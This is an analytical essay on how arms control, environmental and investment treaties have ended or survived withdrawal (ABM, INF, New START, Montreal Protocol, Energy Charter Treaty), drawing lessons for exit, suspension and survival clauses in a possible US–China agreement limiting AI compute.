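North Korea's departure left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in force among all its other members. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would end if either country left. The same was true of the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, some of which had unlimited duration and others a fixed term. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had no end date, and the United States left it in 2002. New START took effect in 2011, lasted the full 15 years it allowed, and expired without a replacement.

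### How the ABM Treaty ended

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay almost defenceless against each other's nuclear missiles. If either built a strong defence, the other would probably build more missiles to get through it. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side two small defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. A later protocol reduced this to one site.

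Either party to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could leave on six months' notice under an extraordinary-events clause, and had to state what the events were. The drafters also expected circumstances to change, so they scheduled a joint review every five years and set up a commission that could discuss strategic changes and propose amendments. But an amendment needed both governments' consent, so a government whose interests had changed had to persuade the other or leave.

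President Reagan did neither, although he announced a large missile defence programme in 1983. His administration argued instead that the treaty allowed more testing of new kinds of defence than earlier administrations had thought, and Congress resisted that reading. By the late 1990s American officials worried more about an attack with a few missiles by a country such as North Korea. President Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty to permit a limited national defence, and Russia refused.

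President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The American note, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, stated that some countries and non-state groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and that recent events had shown some of them to be ready to use such weapons against the United States. This referred to the attacks of 11 September, in which the terrorists used airliners that no missile defence could have stopped. Bush gave a plainer reason in his announcement, transcribed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bush Announces U.S. Withdrawal From ABM Treaty*, saying that the treaty hindered the government's ability to develop defences against future attacks. Any treaty hinders a government that wants to do what it forbids, so this was hardly the kind of extraordinary event that the withdrawal clause required.

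Russia reacted mildly. Putin (2001), in *Pres. Putin's Response to US ABM Withdrawal*, accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal but called the decision mistaken. He also told Russians that the withdrawal did not threaten their security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal* (2001) attributed his restraint to a wish to protect the better relations with the United States that had followed 11 September.

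The two governments were already discussing cuts to their arsenals. *Ballistic missile defence*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that at the end of 2001 they still disagreed about whether those cuts should be legally binding. Russia got the binding treaty it wanted in May 2002, three weeks before the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June. A lawsuit by members of Congress did not stop the American withdrawal. Either side could leave the new treaty on three months' notice without giving a reason.

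Russia did retaliate in one way, by announcing on 14 June that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. This carried out a threat of issue linkage, since the Russian parliament had made its approval of START II depend on the ABM Treaty. But START II had never entered into force, so the United States lost only a prospective benefit.

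The American withdrawal may have had a larger consequence much later. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and an underwater drone, as Russia's answer to it. Russia might have built some of them anyway, and Putin had an interest in blaming Washington. Even if the withdrawal did prompt these weapons, a consequence that appears 16 years later does little to deter a president who is deciding whether to leave a treaty.

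### Leaving because the other side cheated

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side had to eliminate its stock within three years, according to extracts printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987). The treaty had unlimited duration, and its exit clause matched the ABM Treaty's, including the six months' notice.

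In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations involving American launchers in Europe. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, citing the Russian missile as the extraordinary event that justified leaving. American officials also complained that no treaty limited China's large force of such missiles. Russia suspended its obligations too, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

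The United States arguably did not need the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end it. If a treaty has more than two parties, the others can end it on that ground only if they all agree. But a state that relies on a breach may have to prove it, while the exit clause let the United States judge the evidence for itself. NATO governments accepted the American account and blamed Russia, so leaving did little harm to Washington's relations with its allies. The United States cited Russian violations again in 2020, when it left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights.

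The INF Treaty lengthened breakout time even after it ended. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, but it did not send a new launcher for such missiles abroad until 2024. It had destroyed its old missiles and disbanded their units, so it had to rebuild much of the force. The treaty required this destruction at the start, when both governments wanted the agreement, whereas under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft a state would lose its chips only after its government had decided to leave.

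### New START's ten years and one extension

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years. The parties could extend it by up to five years, and either could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events by giving three months' notice.

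New START's first term was due to end 16 days after Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump as president. The Trump administration had wanted to include China and had not agreed on extension terms with Russia. Biden agreed to the full five-year extension, which took effect two days before the treaty would have expired. The process was quick because the treaty already provided for an extension, so the United States did not need another Senate vote. Had the treaty entered into force three weeks earlier, its first term would have ended during Trump's last week in office.

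The five-year extension moved the treaty's end date to 5 February 2026, when Trump was president again. The treaty allowed no further extension, so keeping its legal limits would have required an amendment or a new treaty. In September 2025 the Kremlin instead offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but he apparently did not reply to Russia before the deadline.

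On the day New START expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" and asked for a modernised replacement, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). The next day, his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" for 2026, RFE/RL reported.

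### Suspension without an exit

By then the treaty had been only partly working for three years. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he argued that the earlier treaties came from a climate of trust that no longer existed.

New START had no provision for suspension, and general treaty law does not recognize a loss of trust as grounds for it. The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and continued to treat the treaty as in force, but withheld some of its own data and notifications in response. Helfer observes that international law has doctrines that limit such reciprocal measures, to stop one breach from leading to another. Nobody had the authority to apply those doctrines to Russia and the United States.

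Suspending New START gave Russia most of what it wanted. It could keep refusing to resume American inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic. It did not have to give notice or cite extraordinary events, and it could return whenever it chose. It also promised to stay within the numerical limits, so the United States had no obvious reason to exceed them.

The promise was hard to check because satellites can count missile silos and bombers but cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. The treaty's inspections had checked that. American officials concluded that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but they could not be sure.

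This would be a worse problem for an AI agreement. A few extra warheads among 1,550 make little military difference, while a single hidden training run could produce a system that the agreement exists to prevent. A government that suspended inspections but promised to keep to the compute limit would be asking its rival to take the most important promise on trust. Drafters could close this gap by defining suspension. The text could, for example, let a party suspend only in response to a specified breach and for a set number of days, with inspections continuing throughout. The party would then have to resume full participation or give notice of withdrawal. A state could still ignore these rules, but its rival would know this was a breach and could respond at once.

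### What has replaced New START

No binding limit has replaced New START. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, though the White House press secretary had said she knew of no temporary arrangement. When the six months were up in August, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

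On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) found no timetable or means of verification. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there was no basis for expecting negotiations soon.

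The three governments also disagree about which countries should join. The United States wants China in any new treaty. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it wants them to make large cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Russia wants to count the British and French arsenals, and France has stopped publishing how many warheads it has, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026).

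The lapse has not yet led to a sudden rush of new weapons comparable to a forbidden AI training run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says both countries seem poised to deploy more weapons, but refitting missiles with extra warheads takes months and building new missiles takes years. The two governments therefore still have time to reach some agreement, which the parties to a lapsed AI agreement probably would not have.

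### What each design did

| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Ten years, with an extension of up to five |
| Notice for leaving early | Six months | Six months | Three months |
| In force | October 1972 to June 2002 | June 1988 to August 2019 | February 2011 to February 2026 |
| How it ended | American notice | American notice | End of the term |
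| Main American complaint | Threats from smaller states and terrorists | Russian violation | Russian violations and China's absence |

The treaties without an end date lasted about twice as long as New START. Three cases are too few to show that the lack of an end date was the reason, especially since both of the longer-lasting treaties began during the Cold War, when the two governments were the only superpowers.

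The ABM Treaty's limits continued if nobody did anything, so to end them Bush had to give notice, explain his reasons to Russia and wait six months. New START's limits expired unless the parties acted. Trump did not have to claim that extraordinary events had occurred, and he could leave a Russian offer unanswered. A fixed term therefore helps a government that dislikes an agreement but would rather not be seen to end it. Finke's five-year plan for AI would also lapse by default.

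However, neither government used New START's exit clause, even during the war in Ukraine. The known end date may have helped, because a government that expects a treaty to expire in three years has less reason to accept the consequences of withdrawing now. The date also gave both sides years to prepare a replacement, but they did not use that time, and the date could not make them negotiate.

If New START had renewed automatically, as some investment treaties do, Trump's silence would have kept it in force. He might well have objected, given what he said about it, but he would have had to do so in writing and in time for Russia to respond. Some governments that are merely indifferent would never send such an objection. For an AI agreement, automatic renewal seems the better choice, provided that either party can call for a review of the limits before each term begins.

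### The extraordinary-events clause as a restraint

In 2001, Putin disputed Bush's judgement of the events but not his right to make it. Because the departing state decides for itself whether events justify withdrawal, the clause cannot stop a determined government from leaving, but it can make that government explain itself in public. Other governments can then decide how to react.

The effect of having to explain a withdrawal depends heavily on the audience. In 2001 the American explanation for leaving the ABM Treaty was weak, but Putin wanted good relations and had little to gain by arguing. In 2019 the explanation for leaving the INF Treaty was stronger, and it helped keep allies on the American side. These cases suggest that the requirement helps a state with a good case and does little harm to a state without one.

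Reagan reinterpreted the ABM Treaty rather than withdraw from it, which suggests that leaving a treaty can still seem damaging. But the Soviet Union could have responded by adding thousands of warheads, and fear of that may explain his caution better than any duty to give reasons for withdrawing.

In a treaty with many members, a withdrawing state gives its explanation to governments that remain bound, and they can meet, condemn the withdrawal or ask the UN Security Council to act. In a two-party treaty, the only recipient with a legal stake is the other party, which is about to lose the agreement. Its strongest response is to stop complying as well, which the withdrawing state already expects.

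### A United States–China agreement on AI

Washington and Beijing have so far made only political commitments on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

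These commitments have no exit terms and hardly need them, because either government could stop observing the military understanding without announcing it, and the other might not find out. Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, so cooperation on incidents has not slowed the competition.

A binding compute limit would matter much more to both countries than the ABM Treaty did, and its end could be more dangerous. Putin could stay calm in 2001 because Russia could still destroy the United States after an American withdrawal. A country that fell behind in AI might not have a comparable fallback. If its rival gave notice of withdrawal, it would have strong reasons to start its own preparations the same day, or to consider sabotage. Shut-off devices in each other's data centres, as described earlier, might provide some of the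 missing reassurance if they worked.

The United States argued for ending all three arms control treaties partly because of countries outside them. That argument would at first be weaker against an AI agreement, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. It would grow stronger as other countries caught up, and a limit on the two leaders would help those countries do so. The agreement could let the parties raise the limit together when inspectors confirm that an outsider is approaching it, which would give each government an alternative to leaving. The ABM Treaty had a commission for discussing such changes, but Russia's refusal was enough to block an amendment, so a rule agreed in advance would be more useful than a commission.

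The United States might also withdraw because of a mistaken belief about China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing AI development, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that many claims about Chinese gains are ill-informed, and that officials overreact to them because they fear losing a race, even though benchmarks have consistently shown Chinese models behind. Under an extraordinary-events clause, such a belief would be a sufficient reason to withdraw. Requiring each party to show the other its evidence before giving notice might correct an honest mistake while preserving the right to leave.

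Drafters could also reduce the weakness of a two-party agreement by adding the countries that supply the AI industry. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips or the equipment and materials for producing them. If they joined and promised to withhold supplies from a state that left, their obligations would continue after an American or Chinese withdrawal. Most of them depend on American protection, however, so the arrangement would put much more pressure on China than on the United States, and Chinese negotiators would see this before they signed.

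## Trade penalties and obligations that outlast membership: the Montreal Protocol and the Energy Charter Treaty

Asking chip-supplying countries to withhold chips from a state that leaves an AI agreement would be a form of issue linkage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required its members to stop certain trade with countries that stayed out, and no government has left it. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 relied instead on a survival clause, which keeps some obligations in force after a member leaves. Italy, the EU and several EU governments have left it anyway, and Italy is still defending claims about a decade after it left.

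### When a linked penalty is credible

Suppose a government would gain 10 by leaving an agreement, and the other members threaten a trade penalty that would cost it 15. If the government expects the penalty, it stays. But suppose the penalty would also cost the other members 6 in lost sales. Once the government has left, they will impose the penalty only if they gain more than 6 from it, perhaps by deterring the next departure or protecting their own firms. If the government knows they won't impose it, the threat gives it no reason to stay.

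Trade penalties can also hurt some groups in the country that imposes them more than others. In January 1980 President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and other countries instead, while American farmers lost sales. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the embargo and lifted it in April 1981. A country that imposes a penalty can therefore drop it after an election.

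In the model of economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the only penalty for leaving a treaty is that the remaining members reduce their own efforts a little. Such a treaty can keep many members only if it achieves little more than they would have done alone. Barrett's *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) adds trade and lets members ban it with outsiders. The threat of a ban can then keep every country in without anyone having to carry it out. The threat works only once enough countries have joined, because a small group that stops trading with everyone else mostly hurts itself. Barrett therefore recommends requiring a minimum number of members before a treaty takes effect.

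William Nordhaus simulated a similar scheme in *Climate Clubs* (2015), with the world divided into 15 regions. Members charged a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent kept nearly every region in the club, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff was not enough. The gains from trade stayed roughly constant in the simulation while the cost of compliance rose. A limit on AI would face the same difficulty, since the economic gain from racing might be much larger than an ordinary tariff could offset.

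These are models, and historical evidence is scarcer. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) examined European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including failed ones, which studies of signed treaties miss. Offers of trade concessions made agreement substantially more likely. Poast's *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013) looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are often risky allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those with other alliances, and their allies broke promises less often. But governments may have offered trade mostly to partners they already intended to defend.

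Economic sanctions in general have a worse record. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counted at least partial success in 34 per cent of 204 cases. Robert Pape had argued in 1997 that only 5 of the 40 successes in an earlier edition were real successes. Both counts understate what sanctions can do, because when a threat works early, sanctions may never be imposed.

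### The Montreal Protocol's terms

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. The protocol took effect in 1989, after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Barrett recommends this kind of threshold.

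Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Members later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also considered a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with them, but decided it was not feasible. Members promised not to subsidise exports of CFC technology to non-members.

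Members of the Montreal Protocol could exempt a non-member from the trade bans if it showed with data that it was complying in full. Forethought's category of countries "in good standing" has the same purpose. A government that dislikes an organisation but accepts its limits then has no need to break those limits when it leaves.

Poorer countries had done little to cause ozone depletion and wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave those with low CFC consumption ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also agreed on a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

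The Montreal Protocol's exit clause was lenient by comparison. A member could give notice at any time from four years after it took on the first CFC limits, and leave a year later. It did not have to cite extraordinary events or give any other reason. A founding industrial country could give notice from July 1993.

A country would have gained very little by leaving. If it made no CFCs, it would have lost its legal supply from members, along with any money from the fund. A producer could have sold its CFCs only to other outsiders, whose number fell each year. South Korea expanded production at first, but it also exported refrigerators and cars, and joined in 1992.

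Members gained from carrying out the threat. Without trade bans, CFC production could have moved to non-members, which would have damaged the ozone layer and taken business from firms that complied. Members lost little by cutting off outsiders once the treaty covered most of the market. The bans took effect automatically under the treaty, whereas sanctions on North Korea needed a Security Council vote.

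The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable trade measures. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later with no trade penalty. It avoided buying emission credits that its environment minister estimated would cost about C$14 billion.

### Whether cheap substitutes did the work

A rival explanation is that countries stayed in the Montreal Protocol because compliance was cheap. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it and its competitors had other chemicals to sell. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. A country with those costs and benefits would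 not need the threat of a trade penalty to stay in the agreement.

In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' early cuts in CFC emissions were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. They concluded that the Montreal Protocol may largely have formalized cuts that governments were ready to make anyway.

This explains the behaviour of rich countries better than that of other countries. Skin cancer was a smaller concern in countries where most people have dark skin, and the American figures do not show what a poorer government gained by replacing its equipment. China and India joined only after rich countries promised to pay. South Korea's accession is also better explained by its interest in protecting its export markets. Nobody can measure the separate effect of the trade bans precisely, because every country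 eventually joined, leaving no lasting non-members for comparison.

The 2016 Kigali Amendment suggests that the trade bans still mattered when substitutes were available. It extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, strong greenhouse gases that were the main replacements for CFCs, and bans trade in them with countries outside the amendment from 2033. American manufacturers lobbied for the amendment because they wanted to keep their access to foreign markets and had newer chemicals to sell. The Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, at a time when few environmental treaties could have won a two-thirds majority.

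Under the Montreal Protocol, substitutes and trade measures worked together. Substitutes made the limits cheap enough that a moderate penalty could outweigh the gain from leaving, and they gave some companies a financial interest in the agreement. Frontier AI currently has no such substitute. Companies could still sell models trained below a compute limit, but they would probably see that as a lesser version of the same business.

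The Montreal Protocol's penalties for leaving also did not prevent cheating. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose by about a quarter after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China was a member throughout. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted. Air samples can reveal hidden production of a gas from a great distance, but they cannot reveal a hidden AI training run.

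### The Energy Charter Treaty's 20 years

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors in energy. If a government seizes an investment without compensation or treats it unfairly, Article 26 lets the investor take the government to international arbitration. Under Article 47, a state can withdraw on a year's notice once it has been a member for five years. According to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notifications of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty*, all investments covered when a withdrawal takes effect remain protected for another 20 years.

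The clause exists because an energy project may take decades to repay its cost, and an investor cannot move a power station when a new government takes office. Without the clause, a government could attract the investment, withdraw, and take the power station a year later. The clause does not protect investments made after the withdrawal, so the government still gains some freedom by leaving.

Survival clauses do not seem to keep governments from leaving treaties. Many bilateral investment treaties have them, yet Huikuri and Shim count 176 cases between 1995 and 2021 in which one government ended such a treaty. India alone ended 75. Huikuri and Shim describe the main benefit of leaving as removing the threat of claims by new investors. A survival clause mainly reduces and delays what a government gains by leaving.

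### Italy and the Rockhopper claims

Around the beginning of 2015, Italy gave notice that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty. The National Law Review reported that Italy wanted to save the cost of membership, which would be an odd reason for a rich country to leave. Several investors were threatening claims over cuts to solar subsidies, but Wolters Kluwer's *What's New with the Energy Charter Treaty?* described this as an unlikely motive because the survival clause would protect those investors anyway. Italy's membership ended on 1 January 2016, and existing investments remain protected until 2036. By July 2021 Italy had faced at least seven claims under the clause, for more than $400 million in total, according to the campaign group ClientEarth's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform*.

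The best known of these claims came from Rockhopper, a British oil company that invested in 2014 in Ombrina Mare, an oilfield off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy had banned drilling near the coast in 2010 and lifted the ban in 2012. In December 2015, days before Italy's withdrawal from the treaty took effect, its parliament banned oil and gas production within 12 nautical miles of the coast. The government then refused Rockhopper permission to produce oil.

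Rockhopper began arbitration in 2017. In August 2022 the arbitrators unanimously found that Italy had expropriated the investment without compensation. According to Rockhopper Exploration (2025), they awarded €190 million plus interest from 29 January 2016. Italy had left the treaty four weeks before that date.

Italy then had the award annulled on a ground unrelated to the survival clause. On 2 June 2025, an annulment committee ruled that one of the arbitrators had failed to disclose facts that could raise doubts about his impartiality. *The Rockhopper Annulment*, in the Cambridge International Law Journal, explains that the committee did not need to find actual bias, because it was enough that the award might have been different with another arbitrator.

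Annulment cancels an award but does not end the dispute. Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment and received €31 million in August 2025. It filed a new claim the next month, and a specialist funder is paying the costs, according to Rockhopper Exploration's *Full Year Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). If Rockhopper wins, it must first repay the insurers out of the proceeds. By April 2026 the new case had a tribunal, chaired by Meg Kinnear, a former head of the World Bank's arbitration centre, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026). The tribunal has apparently not yet ruled.

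Italy therefore still has to defend, more than ten years later, a decision it took in the month it left the treaty. The clause remains effective this long partly because private parties enforce it for profit. The British government did not have to make any diplomatic effort for Rockhopper, and the funder and insurers had their own money at stake.

The clause guarantees only that a claim will be heard, and the claim can still fail. In July 2026 an arbitration tribunal rejected another British company's €598.7 million claim over Slovenia's 2022 ban on fracking (Simson, 2026, *Slovenia Defeats $684M Claim Over Fracking Ban*).

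### The EU members' agreement to disapply the clause

Governments in the EU came to see the treaty as an obstacle to phasing out fossil fuels. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and the EU itself left with effect from 28 June 2025. The remaining members modernised the treaty but, according to Aceris Law, a firm that acts for both investors and states, did not change the 20-year clause.

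The EU's members had already tried another approach. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 26 does not apply to a dispute between one member state and an investor from another. Arbitrators kept accepting such cases, so the members wrote the court's position into a treaty among themselves. In the text, attached to *Decision (EU) 2025/1904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), they declare that Article 26 "cannot and never could" support arbitration within the EU. The survival clause therefore has no effect in those disputes either, whether a member left before the agreement or leaves later.

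The EU and all its members except Hungary signed the agreement on 18 February 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) records that it took effect on 25 June, after Sweden and Germany had ratified it. France and Bulgaria ratified it later. The agreement binds each country only once that country has ratified it.

In May 2020, most member countries had similarly agreed to end the investment treaties between pairs of EU countries. Squire Patton Boggs (2026), a law firm, notes that they also ended the treaties' survival clauses.

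The Energy Charter Treaty supports a narrow version of the claim that a survival clause binds only until those who could waive it agree to do so, because the EU members' waiver has three limits.

- **Other countries' investors keep their rights.** The agreement's preamble accepts this. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some parties modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for it. Otherwise they may do so only if the treaty does not prohibit it and the change neither affects the others' rights nor defeats the treaty's purpose. Colli Vignarelli, in *Reflections at the Sunset*, examines the EU's plan against these tests.
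- **Arbitrators need not accept the waiver.** They have so far decided "overwhelmingly" against the EU's reading of the treaty, according to Cuatrecasas' *The EU reinforces its position against intra-EU arbitration under the ECT* (2026). At least one tribunal has accepted it. The rulings mostly predate the new agreement, and a binding treaty may carry more weight than the declarations that came before it.
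- **Courts outside the EU may enforce the awards.** EU members regard awards against one another's governments as unenforceable, but investors can pursue a government's assets elsewhere.

The third limit has already worked against Poland in Singapore, where a court early in 2026 upheld a £183 million award to two British subsidiaries of an Australian mining company. According to Aceris Law, the court thought Article 26 applies to disputes within the EU, because the Energy Charter Treaty gives priority to whichever rule favours the investor more. It also thought the EU objection would not apply to cases British investors began after the end of 2020, when EU law ceased to apply in Britain. The ruling does not bind Rockhopper's new tribunal, but this reasoning would cover Rockhopper, a British company that filed its new claim in 2025.

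The members could waive what they owed one another as governments, but they have had less success in removing rights that companies can assert before a tribunal. A waiver also requires governments to want the same thing. EU members could agree because most were defending claims and their investors could still use national courts. Italy and Britain have both left the treaty but have not made such an agreement with each other.

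### A survival clause in an AI agreement

In an AI agreement, a survival clause might keep inspectors in a former member's data centres for ten years after it left. The other parties could waive that obligation, but between the United States and China this would hardly be a danger. If an American president wanted to race China on AI, China would have no reason to release the United States from inspections. If both governments wanted to race, they could end the whole agreement by consent, including the survival clause.

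Waiver is a greater risk in an agreement with many members. If American allies did most of the inspecting in the United States, a president could press them to drop the inspections, as EU members dropped arbitration among themselves. Drafters could guard against this by requiring each state to accept inspections as a duty owed to every member, including its rivals, so that a group of allies could not lawfully waive it.

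Enforcement is the larger problem. A claim under the Energy Charter Treaty's clause can end in an order to pay money, which a court in Singapore or Washington can enforce by seizing a bank account. A court has no similar way to make a former member admit inspectors, so if one refused, the others would have only the remedies they have for any breach.

Drafters could back part of the duty with a large deposit, which each member would place in a third country and lose if it expelled inspectors during the survival period. The deposit could go to the other members, giving them a reason to claim it. This might deter a medium-sized country, but it would have little effect on a government that expected AI to transform its economy. The United States and China would probably not place a sum large enough to matter under another country's control.

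Survival clauses in existing investment treaties could also work against an AI agreement. A government that enforced a compute limit might have to shut down or restrict a foreign company's data centre, much as Italy stopped Rockhopper's oilfield. The owner could then claim compensation under an investment treaty, and the government would still face such claims for many years after leaving that treaty. Members of an AI agreement could agree to exclude these claims among themselves, with clearer wording than the EU used and before anyone had invested in reliance on the old rules. Investors from countries outside the agreement would keep their rights.

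### Access to chips, cloud computing and models

Several proposals would use access to AI to encourage countries to join an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol used access to trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether countries regulate AI to an agreed standard. Other states would refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries, and would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with members, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting them.

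The import ban in the first proposal resembles a measure that the Montreal Protocol's members gave up, a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell from a shirt or a spreadsheet whether an uncertified AI system helped to design it. A ban on AI services from outsiders would be easier to apply, since governments would only have to identify the provider.

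The inputs differ in how quickly a departing state would feel their loss.

| Benefit of membership | What the state keeps after leaving | When the loss begins to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Every chip already delivered | Over several years, as its chips age |
| Chipmaking equipment | The machines, without the makers' parts and engineers | Gradually, as machines break down |
| Cloud computing in another country | Its data | The same day |
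| A frontier model run by a foreign provider | Work it has already done with the model | The same day |
| A share of AI profits | Past payments | At the next payment |

A state could finish a forbidden training run long before a chip embargo weakened it. Restricting cloud services and hosted models to members would therefore work better. It would also make ordinary businesses in member countries dependent on the agreement, and they would lobby against leaving, as American manufacturers lobbied for the Kigali Amendment.

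The United States already uses part of this leverage by limiting China's access to advanced chips, so it cannot threaten to impose those same limits if China withdraws from an agreement. Linkage would give China a reason to stay only if membership first brought it something substantial, such as more chips, subject to inspection, or access to computing abroad. Many American politicians would object that this strengthened a rival.

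Denying countries chips also encourages them to find alternatives. Cheap substitutes for CFCs helped the Montreal Protocol by replacing what members had promised to give up, but a substitute for American chips would weaken an AI agreement by replacing the benefit that members stood to lose. The longer China goes without foreign chips, the more it invests in its own, and the less a future offer of access would be worth to it.

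### If the departing state supplies the chips

These penalties would be strongest against countries that buy AI inputs and weakest against the United States. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, supply much of the software and equipment for making them, and own the largest cloud services. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters found that about three-quarters of the computing power it covered was in the United States. If the United States left an agreement, the remaining members, not the United States, would worry about losing access to AI inputs.

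The United States still depends on other countries. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design, South Korea makes most of their specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Together these countries could stop the United States from adding much new computing power. But ASML's machines use a light source built in California, so the United States could retaliate against the supplier most able to hurt it. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection. A threat from them to cut off supplies would not be credible, since carrying it out might harm them far more than an American withdrawal would.

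China has more freedom to act. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. Within weeks, under a truce, China suspended the controls, and the United States suspended a new export rule and halved one of its tariffs. This suggests that control of a scarce input can change American policy quickly. But the same threat might not keep a president in an agreement if he or she believed that leaving would win the race in AI, and each use gives the United States more reason to find other suppliers.

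The other members may have the most influence through access to their markets. If they admitted AI services only from countries inside the agreement, American AI companies would lose revenue in Europe, Japan and elsewhere when the United States left, and some of them might oppose leaving. Unlike DuPont, they would have no better product ready whose sales depended on the limits, so they would compare their lost foreign sales with what they could earn from unrestricted training.

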